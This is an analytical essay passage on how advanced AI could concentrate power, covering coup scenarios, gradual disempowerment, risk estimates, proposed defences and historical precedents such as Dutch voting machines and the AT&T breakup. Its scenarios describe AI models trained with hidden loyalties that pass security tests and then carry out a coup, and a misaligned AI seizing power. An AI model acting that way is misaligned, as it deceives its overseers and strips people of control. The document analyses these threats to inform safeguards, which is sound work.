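This protection has never been complete. The Khmer Rouge found enough people to carry out the murder of a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they still depended on people. Full automation would remove even that limit. Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could also replace loyal supporters with AI.

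### Seizing power with AI's help

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In a post introducing their report, they summarise the danger in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. The usual account of AI takeover is much the same, except that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) seizes power for itself. Some safeguards therefore work against both.

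Most of the report concerns how a small group could gain control of the AI. The most open way is to build systems that obey one person. A head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law, and a war or an arms race would give the army a reason to deploy it before it had proper safeguards. A leader could also take control without military AI, by using loyal AI in government offices to run surveillance, censorship and propaganda until no effective opponents remained. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls this autocratisation and notes that the leader may have been elected.

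A company head would more likely work in secret. In the report's example, a chief executive first replaces employees with AI that obeys only him or her. The AI workforce then builds the next generation of models with a hidden loyalty, which those models pass on to their successors. Eventually the army buys robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup once they are in service. A few compromised systems could supply an entire workforce, far more than the one post a human spy can fill.

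A group could also take control by keeping the best AI for itself. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a short lead might be enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously, the same few months will contain far more progress. If research went ten times faster (a figure chosen only for illustration), a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Police and armies might then be unable to defend themselves against the leader's AI without using that AI themselves.

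A small force can be enough for a coup. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken control of a country by persuading the other troops to stay out of it. A group that could hack into military AI and disable it would not have to persuade anyone.

Taking one country is still a long way from controlling the world. Davidson and colleagues think the best strategy for a would-be world ruler may be to first seize the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. 80,000 Hours describes one way this could happen without a war: the leader's economy grows until it dwarfs everyone else's. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output. For a country to go from a quarter to 99 per cent, the ratio of its economy to the rest of the world's would have to rise 297-fold. If its economy grew 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else's,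 that would take about 60 years, during which rivals could copy, trade or form alliances. If the ratio doubled every year, it would take a little over eight. The route is therefore plausible only if AI progress speeds up further AI research and the leader keeps the benefits.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone planning it. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to work, which gives people an influence that is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

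In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, reliably get coffee to the customer because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because she does useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

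The argument is that as people become less necessary, they lose both deliberate and unplanned influence. AI pursues whatever the systems already reward, including things that are bad for people, more effectively than humans did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

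Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would go along with this. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Copying software is much faster than training a person, which takes years. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Expectations speed up the change too, because students who think software will soon do a job have little reason to train for it. By the time the software is ready, fewer people can do the work instead.

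In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy by economic measures.

Kulveit and colleagues call the American labour share remarkably stable over more than a century, which seems to conflict with the decline that Allen and Weyl report for most advanced economies. Both can be roughly true, since a labour share in the mid-60s percent that falls by a tenth is still in the high 50s. Either way, the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI being able to replace human thinking in general, which earlier machines could not do.

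A gradual loss of influence could leave a few people in charge rather than AI. Rose Hadshar, one of the three who wrote the coup report, described such a scenario in an interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Americans go on voting, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and people are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, "including over the resistance of others". By that definition, voters' contentment is very weak evidence that they still hold power. Whether they do depends on what would happen if they objected, which they never do in Hadshar's scenario.

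The two processes can also combine. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which an American company, Apex AI, automates its own research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into one classified project. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict disaster. By 2035 the executives could seize control outright, but they don't need to because their AI already drafts and evaluates most of the proposals.

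### The estimates of November 2026

The post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

Those conditions make a large difference to the overall risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that alignment has a 60 per cent chance of being solved if it does, puts the chance of both at 42 per cent. For that person, the estimate adds about 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Any risk in worlds where alignment fails is additional.

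Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without such a partner add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The main obstacle on these routes is the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance with the head of government removes that obstacle, since the person who should send in the regulators is now a partner. Whether the courts, the legislature and the army can still stop the pair depends on how far AI has replaced the people in them. An autocrat already controls those institutions at home but has to overtake the democracies in AI.

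nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a forecaster's beliefs consistent, but it cannot add information about the world. It can also magnify small differences of opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that one route to a takeover requires four steps in sequence. One sensible person could easily give each step a 70 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, while another gives each 50 per cent. The first would then put the probability of the whole route at 24 per cent, and the second at 6 per cent.

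Expert judgement on such questions can be unstable. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but when they were asked about all human occupations, the date moved to 2116. The questions differ slightly, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by anything except the wording. The scenarios are also less independent than one might assume from their number. Hadshar helped write the coup report and wrote an article on the same subject for 80,000 Hours, and the estimates appeared in the newsletter of the organisation where she works.

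The comparison between routes holds up despite these doubts. A forecaster who is wrong about the overall risk may still be right that company leaders face an obstacle that heads of government do not, and anyone can check the argument for this. A legislature shouldn't budget on the basis of the 23 per cent figure, but it would be foolish to write safeguards that cover only companies.

### What might keep power dispersed

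Almost everyone stands to lose if a few people take control, including most of those who are powerful now. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason why power might stay dispersed, though it ranks the problem among the world's most pressing. Voters, civil society and the media will fight newcomers who try to displace them, and mature democracies almost never have coups. Ordinary regulation might also redistribute the gains from automation before they turn into political power.

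People can resist in this way only if they know what is happening. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons they might not. Companies and governments could keep their AI work secret, change could be too fast for anyone to follow, and the AI advisers people rely on could be subtly biased towards the companies that built them. Fragmentation helps centralisation because a public that has lost its shared facts will struggle to notice a gradual seizure of power, let alone agree on a response.

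Competition between AI companies is another check. As long as several have equally good models, none can dictate terms. This check fails if the first company to automate AI research pulls away from the rest, which depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Runaway progress might never happen, or it might slow down and let the other companies catch up. Useful abilities such as persuasion might also have a low limit, in which case even a large lead would bring less power than the scenarios assume.

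Slow adoption would also make a takeover harder. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through important institutions only as fast as organisations change, and armies have good reasons to be cautious about autonomous weapons. Plotters, like autocrats, also cannot be sure that their AI will keep obeying them. The estimate by nonplus leaves this doubt out because it assumes that developers have solved alignment. Technical safety research could remove the doubt and so make AI more useful to plotters, unless developers also settle whose orders it should follow.

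Sceptics make a different case against gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. A long interruption would give laws and unions time to adapt. It would not refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, though, because that argument depends on AI continuing to improve but not on it improving quickly. There is also some historical reason to doubt that a state neglects its citizens as soon as it can do without their taxes. Norway draws a large income from oil and has stayed democratic. But it was a settled democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

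Together, these checks make a takeover by a lone company leader look unlikely unless AI progress is very fast. They are weaker against an elected leader allied with an AI company, because that leader runs the state, which is the strongest check.

### Defences and their costs

No single safeguard covers every route, and most of the proposals are forms of containment.

| Route | Relevant defences | Family | Main cost or weakness |
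|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader acting alone | Audits for hidden loyalties; whistleblower protection; sale of internal models to outsiders | Containment | Auditors need deep access; dangerous abilities spread |
| Head of government allied with an AI company | AI that refuses unlawful orders; several suppliers | Containment | A leader may change the law; duplicate systems cost more |
| The same alliance | The best AI for legislatures and auditors | Mobilisation | More people can leak or misuse it |
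| Autocracy overtaking the democracies | Export controls on chips | Containment | Controls get harder to keep up as training gets cheaper |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI tools that help citizens reason and coordinate | Mobilisation | May not restore bargaining power |
| Gradual disempowerment and coups | People kept in essential posts | Withdrawal | Automated rivals may be faster and cheaper |

Law-following AI is the most direct replacement for soldiers who refuse illegal orders. Cotra wants the government to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them to do otherwise. She adds that a third party would have to verify this. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules for legitimate uses of AI in fields such as military work, cyber operations and AI research, and give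 advice on ambiguous cases.

The people most likely to abuse the state can often change its laws. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it. AI that obeyed whatever statute was in force would have served the dictatorship from then on. AI trained to check whether a law was validly made might have rejected the act because the police had kept the elected Communist deputies out of the chamber. But the software would then be deciding whether laws are constitutional, and a democracy has good reason to hesitate before giving any company's product that role. A human soldier can also refuse an order that is lawful but monstrous. Training AI to do the same would restore more of the check that human soldiers provide, but the army might then disobey a legitimate government for reasons the AI's developer chose.

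Audits address the hidden loyalties that public rules cannot reach. They also guard against AI takeover, because an auditor who looks for a loyalty to the chief executive may also find goals that nobody intended. 80,000 Hours warns that such loyalties could be very hard to detect from outside, especially if one company has far better AI than its auditors. Keeping auditors independent is even harder. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment, signed by AI executives and President Trump in September 2026, that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Under such an arrangement, a chief executive with a compliant board could in effect choose the auditor.

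Wide access to the best AI makes it harder for a group to gain power by keeping it for itself. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that competitors, critics and governments could use it too. She prefers this to engineering a close race between several companies, because a tight race leaves each of them less time for safety work. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best models widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Congress could then use AI of the same quality to scrutinise what the president's AI produced, a form of mobilisation that strengthens an institution. Even with equal access, however, a company that can afford to run a million copies of a model keeps a large advantage over a committee that can afford a hundred.

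The sources disagree most about splitting control, the most familiar of these ideas. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers that a government lead the first AGI project, because corporate boards were not designed or tested to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. nonplus's estimates support the opposite preference, since most of the risk in them involves heads of government. A state-led project would reduce the risk of a company taking over alone, but it would also bring company and government together, and an alliance between them is among the largest risks in those estimates. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that government oversight can make a takeover by a company harder and one by officials easier.

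The solution is to avoid giving either governments or AI companies sole control of AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's models doesn't affect every ministry. 80,000 Hours suggests contracts between governments and AI companies that limit the influence of both, and data centres in democracies outside the United States. These measures cost money and slow progress, and each additional site is another place from which someone could steal a model. They also conflict with the obvious response to an autocracy that is catching up, which is to pool everything in one national project, as the government does in the Apex story. Fear of a foreign autocracy taking control can therefore make it easier for a few people to take control at home.

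Gradual disempowerment is the hardest scenario to stop, because there may be no plot to expose. People could lose their influence as they lose their jobs, even if every AI system obeys the law and its owner. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Redistribution could keep people fed, but whoever controls the state could withdraw it.

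The closest equivalent to withdrawal is keeping people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as those who would have to arrest an opposition leader or fire on a crowd. The economic pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe make this harder, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Waiting is much less of a disadvantage in a police force or an election office, where no enemy is racing to act first. Whistleblower protection makes conspiracy riskier for company executives and officials, though it also lets some secrets leak. It depends on keeping people in the same posts, because it only works while there are still employees who know what is going on.

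## Historical cases: paper ballots, broken monopolies and public media

Democracies tried all three kinds of defence on earlier technologies, from voting computers and telephone monopolies to radio and the atomic bomb. None of those technologies could do most people's jobs, so these cases can't establish what will work against AI. But each case shows what a defence depended on, and we can check whether the same condition holds now.

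### The Dutch return to paper

The Netherlands adopted and abandoned voting machines early. A 1965 law permitted them, the government actively promoted them after 1994, and the country abolished them in 2008 (Jacobs and Pieters, *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, 2009). Municipalities liked the quick results and the modern image. On the most common model, made by the Dutch company Nedap, voters pressed a button for their candidate and the machine stored the vote in its memory, with no paper record. Poll workers could compare the machine's total with the number of people who had voted, but the software had already processed the figures they were checking.

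Officials had thought more about breakdowns than about fraud. Their rules required a storage failure rate of one in a million and protection against power cuts, but did not mention recounts. Only one testing institute saw the source code, and its reports were secret. Campaigners later obtained government documents that showed how far the authorities had outsourced elections to their suppliers, according to *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, a case study by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections abroad.

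In 2006 Rop Gonggrijp founded a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" and got hold of some Nedap voting machines. The campaigners worked out how the software functioned and showed that they could make a machine miscount votes, or even play chess, just by swapping the chips that held its program. They also showed that an eavesdropper could pick up radio signals from the display and tell when someone voted for one party, because its name contained an accented letter that changed the screen's refresh rate. They presented their findings on national television seven weeks before a general election.

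The minister ordered new chips and seals for the Nedap machines. The intelligence service then found that touch-screen machines from another supplier, Sdu, leaked enough signal that someone outside the polling station might reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the vote, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10 per cent of voters, including those in Amsterdam. The campaigners had complained mainly that nobody could check the count, but the law barely covered that. These first machines were suspended because they put the secrecy of the ballot at risk, which the law did protect.

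In *Voting with confidence* (2007), which Jacobs helped to write, the Election Process Advisory Commission preferred paper ballots because people could understand and verify them. But it hoped to avoid counting by hand. It proposed a machine that only printed the voter's choice. The voter would check the printed ballot and put it in a box, and a scanner would count the ballots in 15 to 30 minutes. The commission advised against machines that kept both an electronic and a paper record, partly because voters would still have to rely on software to store their votes correctly.

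This compromise failed for practical reasons. A prototype printer with enough shielding to stop radio leaks weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of them individually looked unmanageable. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) reports that a district court withdrew approval from every Nedap machine in October 2007. The government chose paper in May 2008, and parliament rejected even a plan for poll workers to type the paper votes into counting machines. A bill to revive the printer proposal failed in the lower house in 2016, according to an update to the blog post *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015).

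The whole reversal took only about two years because the Dutch still had everything that paper voting needs. When the minister suspended the machines in 2006, some districts went back to paper within three weeks. A country that had closed its polling stations in favour of voting by phone would have had much more to rebuild.

The change made voting harder for some people. The commission acknowledged that no voting method fully protects every principle of a fair election, and paper ballots are hard to use for blind people and citizens abroad. It wanted internet voting for citizens abroad and telephone voting for people who could not get to a polling station or use its equipment. International IDEA found that, as of December 2023, Dutch voters abroad could download a ballot but still had to return it by post.

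### What a citizen must be able to check

About two million Germans used Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election, and two voters challenged the result. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* let the result stand but ruled that the use of the machines had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge.

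The court derived this from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. An election transfers power from the people to parliament, and voters have good reason to trust the transfer only if they can check it themselves. Elections are also the business of all citizens, so specialists cannot check them on everyone's behalf. The judges wanted checks that could both expose manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. The second purpose matters more as it becomes easier for losing candidates to forge evidence of fraud.

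The judges also worried about scale. Someone who wants to falsify a paper election has to tamper with ballots in many places and will probably get caught, but a single altered program can change every vote on every machine that runs it. An on-screen confirmation doesn't prove that the machine recorded the vote correctly, and a printed total shows only that the machine processed as many votes as there were voters.

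In the most demanding part of its ruling, the court held that the official testing and sealing of the machines could not make up for the loss of public checking. Publishing the test reports or even the source code would not have been enough either, because only specialists can evaluate this material, and they do so long before anyone votes. The court allowed machines that also produce a paper record the voter can inspect, and scanners that count marked ballots. It accepted postal voting as an exception because it lets more people take part.

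A Dutch experiment shows how strict this standard is. In 2004 two regional water boards let people vote online with a system called RIES. About 120,000 people used it, though it failed to raise turnout. Before the election, the organisers published a table with a coded fingerprint, or hash, of every vote that each anonymous voter could cast. Afterwards they published the votes they had received. Voters could look up their own votes, and anyone could recalculate the result, as researchers at Radboud University did. In one respect this is better than a ballot box, because nobody can trace an individual paper ballot into the total. But people who don't understand hashes have to trust a cryptographer that the table proves anything.

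People may not believe a vote count even when it can be checked. Georgia recounted about five million paper ballots by hand after the 2020 US presidential election and confirmed Joe Biden's win, but many of Donald Trump's supporters still believed he had won. Brazil's electronic voting machines, by contrast, print no individual ballots. Nobody has proved large-scale fraud there, but Jair Bolsonaro spent years attacking the machines' credibility, and after he lost the presidency, his supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. Paper ballots help people who are willing to look at the evidence. *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) treats building trust and managing distrust as separate tasks that need different strategies.

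The comparison with AI fails mainly because voting is so simple. A voter chooses from a fixed list every few years, in a procedure that the state controls from start to finish. News, phone calls and political arguments have no comparable paper record to check. Paper ballots record votes accurately, but they don't stop a forged recording from changing how people vote.

The ruling applies only to elections, but the court's reasoning about experts may be useful elsewhere. If a welfare office lets an AI model decide who gets a benefit, auditing the model or publishing its parameters would leave applicants as dependent on specialists as the German voters were. A written decision with reasons, based on a file the applicant can read and dispute, would come closer to what the judges wanted.

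### Breaking up the trusts

The American antitrust movement began with a fear of private power as well as high prices. Senator John Sherman, for whom the Sherman Act of 1890 is named, argued that a nation that would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the necessities of life. Allen told Gultasli that the corporations of the first Gilded Age sought to control both political structures and the economy. She called for another era of trust-busting and cited the work of Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who opposed large concentrations of economic power.

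Standard Oil, the best-known case, used its control of oil transport to shut out rival refiners and drillers until the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) estimate in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9 per cent after the break-up compared with similar technologies, with a margin of error from about 5 to 25 per cent.

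Sherman was worried about power, however, which patents don't measure. John D. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer as their prices rose. Other reforms of the period dealt with political influence more directly. In 1907 Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates, and from 1913 voters rather than state legislatures elected senators. It is therefore hard to tell how much the breakup itself did for democracy.

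Allen also compared today's technology companies with the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow until the state could no longer control it. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773 and transferred its government of India to the Crown in 1858. The transfer did not give Indians power, so a state can curb an overly powerful company without making anyone else freer.

### The AT&T settlement of 1956

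The American telephone monopoly is more informative because the government tried two different remedies on the same company. AT&T controlled the Bell System, which ran most local telephone networks, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to break up the company. The 1956 settlement left it whole but required it to license all its existing patents for free and barred it from entering other industries.

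The licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force. In *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how much others built on these patents by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. These citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 in total, over the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start.

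Almost none of this happened in telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up. The journal version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), again finds a lasting increase only in other markets. Free patents let rivals build telephones with Bell's technology, but that did not help much without access to customers. Bell's local companies refused to connect rivals' telephones to their lines and bought their own equipment from Western Electric.

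The government sued Bell again in 1974, and the breakup ten years later separated the local networks from the rest of the company. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting in Bell's fields then rose by 19 per cent relative to similar fields, or about 1,065 patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its output of important inventions did not fall. Western Electric's share of the equipment that the Bell companies bought dropped from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The official in charge of the case had to resist pressure from the Defense Department to settle, and AI companies with military customers could expect to benefit from similar pressure.

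The two remedies suggest that if an AI company controlled the data centres, the app store or the office software through which people use AI, forcing it to release its models might help inventors in other fields but leave its own market closed. Opening that market would require separating the businesses or guaranteeing rivals equal access, a question that current competition policy also faces.

Several differences weaken the analogy. A capable model might be dangerous in the wrong hands, which a telephone patent was not. Patents also expire and describe inventions that a competent engineer can reproduce, while an AI company's lead depends partly on computing power, which a licence does not transfer. Antitrust law was also slow. Standard Oil was broken up 21 years after the Sherman Act, and Bell ten years after the second lawsuit. In scenarios where AI takes over AI research, who ends up in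 control could depend on what happens within a few months.

### Who may own a broadcaster

The United States limited ownership of radio and television from early on instead of waiting for a monopoly to form. Regulators feared that a few networks would decide what the whole country heard. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules that led NBC to sell one of its two radio networks, which became ABC. The FCC also capped the number of stations one owner could hold, and in 1975 it banned new combinations of a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same city.

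The limits kept ownership dispersed for decades, but they did less to make programming varied. Most local television stations had different owners but showed programmes from the same three networks. Something similar could easily happen with AI, since a thousand competing apps add little pluralism if they all run on the same two or three models.

The limits were also easy to remove. In 1996 Congress abolished the national cap on radio stations, and within a few years Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to roughly 1,200. Powerful companies can persuade legislatures to repeal the rules that restrain them.

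Scarcity provided much of the legal justification. Only a limited number of stations can broadcast without interfering with one another, so the government had to choose who got a licence, and it could attach conditions. American courts did not let it treat newspapers the same way, because anyone could in principle start one. AI models are more like newspapers in this respect, since nobody needs a frequency to release one. A government would therefore have to find another basis for ownership limits, such as the small number of companies that can afford the computing power.

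### The bomb and its scarce material

Nuclear non-proliferation is the usual precedent for restricting AI itself. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear material.

Inspectors can do this because the material is hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a simple bomb needs, and separating enough of it takes a large, specialised plant. Knowledge has spread much further than weapons have. A physics graduate can learn how a bomb works, but that knowledge is of little military use without about 25 kilograms of the right isotope.

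Kapoor and Narayanan's point that AI has no such bottleneck is strongest once a model exists and people can copy it. Before then, advanced chips are the closest equivalent. Few factories can make them, and large numbers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But chips are also ordinary commercial goods with many legitimate uses. More efficient training also keeps increasing what a given number of chips can do, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed comparatively little.

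Non-proliferation also divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their arsenals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. An AI treaty on this model could slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would also protect the lead of whoever had them first. Protecting that lead might be tolerable for a weapon that states keep in silos, but it would be much harder to accept for a technology that its owners use every day to run economies and influence opinion.

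### Media for democratic citizens

American intellectuals faced an early version of the mobilisation problem around 1940. They wanted to unite the country against fascism, but many believed that radio and film, with one voice addressing a mass audience, had helped to make Germans obedient, and that the same methods might do the same to Americans. The media historian Fred Turner describes their answer in *The Democratic Surround* (2013).

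Social scientists such as the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson wanted media that would let people form their own views and still feel part of a whole. Designers who had fled Germany, among them Herbert Bayer of the Bauhaus art school, knew how to build such media. In *Road to Victory*, a 1942 exhibition at New York's Museum of Modern Art, Bayer arranged huge photographs at different heights and angles along a winding path. Visitors had to put the story together as they walked. *The Family of Man* (1955) used similar methods with 503 photographs from 68 countries, and the US government sent copies around the world.

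Nobody measured whether these exhibitions made visitors more democratic. Turner sees a limit in the design, because visitors could choose where to look only among the things curators had selected. The same objection applies to a chatbot that offers balanced arguments on every question, because its users may reason freely about the options and never learn which ones the developer left out.

Allen and Weyl credit this generation with inspiring much of today's interactive culture, from participatory art to social media. They also admit that this culture went badly wrong when platforms began to maximise advertising revenue and fed polarisation. Part of the reason may be that a personalised feed shows each user different content, whereas museum visitors take different paths through the same room and can argue about it afterwards. An interactive medium therefore needs to give people something in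 common as well as freedom to choose, and a museum provided that common experience without anyone having to plan it.

### Licklider's warning

Publicly funded computing had a similar aim and far more money. In the 1960s, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote papers about how computers could improve human problem-solving. He expected home consoles, linked in a huge network, to make most citizens "informed about, and interested in, and involved in, the process of government". The Technology Liberation Front's *Government transparency as the object of computing* (2010) takes this wording from a history of the internet.

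He could act on this because from 1962 he ran the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had the largest budget for computer research of any federal agency. According to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), he divided the money among a handful of organisations. Eight of the first nine worked on time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The government report that led to the creation of his office had not mentioned time-sharing. One official's idea of what computers were for thus shaped the field, and his successors at ARPA built the network from which the internet grew.

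By 1979 Licklider was worried about who would benefit from computing. He argued that decisions about computing should serve the public interest and also give members of the public the means to take part in the decisions that would shape their future. Allen and Weyl read this as a warning that design and investment would determine whether the digital revolution made pluralism easier or harder to achieve.

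Later events partly support his view. Public money produced open technical standards that anyone could use to send data or publish a web page, but no public way to prove one's identity or find information. Private companies built those services and came to dominate them. Estonia's government built its own digital identity system, which shows that a state could have chosen otherwise.

But Licklider's career is an awkward model for democratic control of AI. He worked for the military, chose his grantees himself and never had to consult voters. His programme left people free largely because its results were open and no central body could forbid others from building on them. A public AI project that kept its models secret and coordinated everyone else's work would have a budget like his but lack that safeguard. Governments also no longer dominate funding as they did in Licklider's time, since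 private companies now far outspend them on AI.

### The falling success of mass protest

Citizens who want to keep or regain power may eventually have to confront a government, and they now win less often. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2025) presented data showing that, over the past 125 years, mainly nonviolent campaigns to remove a national government or win independence have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has been falling, and it has fallen fastest in the past ten years. An earlier count by Chenoweth, from 2020, put that rate at about 65 per cent in the 1990s and below 34 per cent in the 2010s.

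Successful movements attract people from all parts of society, vary their tactics and make repression backfire. Above all, they get the people a ruler depends on to stop cooperating. When Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in Serbia in 2000, police officers ordered to fire on demonstrators pretended not to hear, and activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised they had won.

Chenoweth argues that autocrats have studied these methods and now teach one another how to defeat them. They train police to regard friendly protesters as foreign agents and split up the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread. They jail selected opponents on terrorism charges instead of shooting crowds. Myanmar's military rulers shut down the internet to stop people organising, but turned it back on when they wanted news of an atrocity to spread.

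A less gloomy explanation for part of the decline is that more weak movements are being counted. Chenoweth says that people are using these methods far more than ever before. If protests have become easier to start, more weak movements will enter the count, and the average success rate will fall even if strong movements succeed as often as they used to. But this doesn't easily explain why armed campaigns have also become less successful. Their decline fits better with governments having become harder to beat.

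Most of the decline came before generative AI was widely available, so it does not measure AI's effect. Chenoweth thinks AI mainly helps rulers with propaganda, targeted repression and dividing their opponents, and less with keeping their own forces loyal. That last limit may not hold if AI systems take over policing, as in the coup scenarios, because there will be no human officers to ignore orders by pretending not to hear them.

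AI can help movements too. During Russian elections in 2018, activists used software to search footage from polling-station cameras for unusual motion around the ballot boxes. It found hundreds of apparent cases of ballot stuffing. Anyone could watch the clips and judge them, so the evidence met something like the German court's standard even though the search had required experts. Russia's government stayed in power despite the exposure because the people it depended on continued to obey it.

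### Reasoning from chosen cases

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded, so anyone who looks only at them will overestimate how often a defence works. The US government filed an antitrust suit against IBM in 1969 and dropped it 13 years later, and in 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Japan's public programme to build intelligent computers in the 1980s had far less influence than Licklider's.

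The Dutch reversal shows that a modern country can give up a voting technology after adopting it. It provides little evidence about how often a pressure group with a few borrowed machines will succeed, because Gonggrijp had unusual technical skills, a general election weeks away and a law on ballot secrecy that happened to suit his purpose.

Comparisons within a case are more informative than the case itself. Bell had to license its patents for free in 1956 and was broken up in 1984, so the difference in results gives some evidence about how the two remedies compare, though the technology and regulations had also changed. The patent studies also compare affected fields with similar unaffected ones, which helps to rule out a general boom in invention. But the sample is tiny. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that Bell was the only monopolist the United States broke up in the past century under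 the main antimonopoly section of the Sherman Act. Chenoweth's sample is better because it includes the movements that failed.

If historians tend to pick successes, the faults that appear even in those cases deserve more weight than the achievements. The 1956 settlement left the telephone monopoly intact for 28 years, the station limits depended on continued support from Congress, and the nuclear treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. Anyone proposing a similar defence against AI would need a reason to expect a better result.

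## Experiments on withdrawal: what happens when people leave online platforms

Experiments can separate the effect of a defence from everything else that was changing at the time, which historical cases rarely allow. Withdrawal is fairly easy to test because many people will leave a platform for a few weeks if paid. All the studies from before 2025 concern social media, not AI, but they are still relevant because they show what people gain and lose when they give up a digital channel, and what they turn to instead.

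### How a deactivation experiment works

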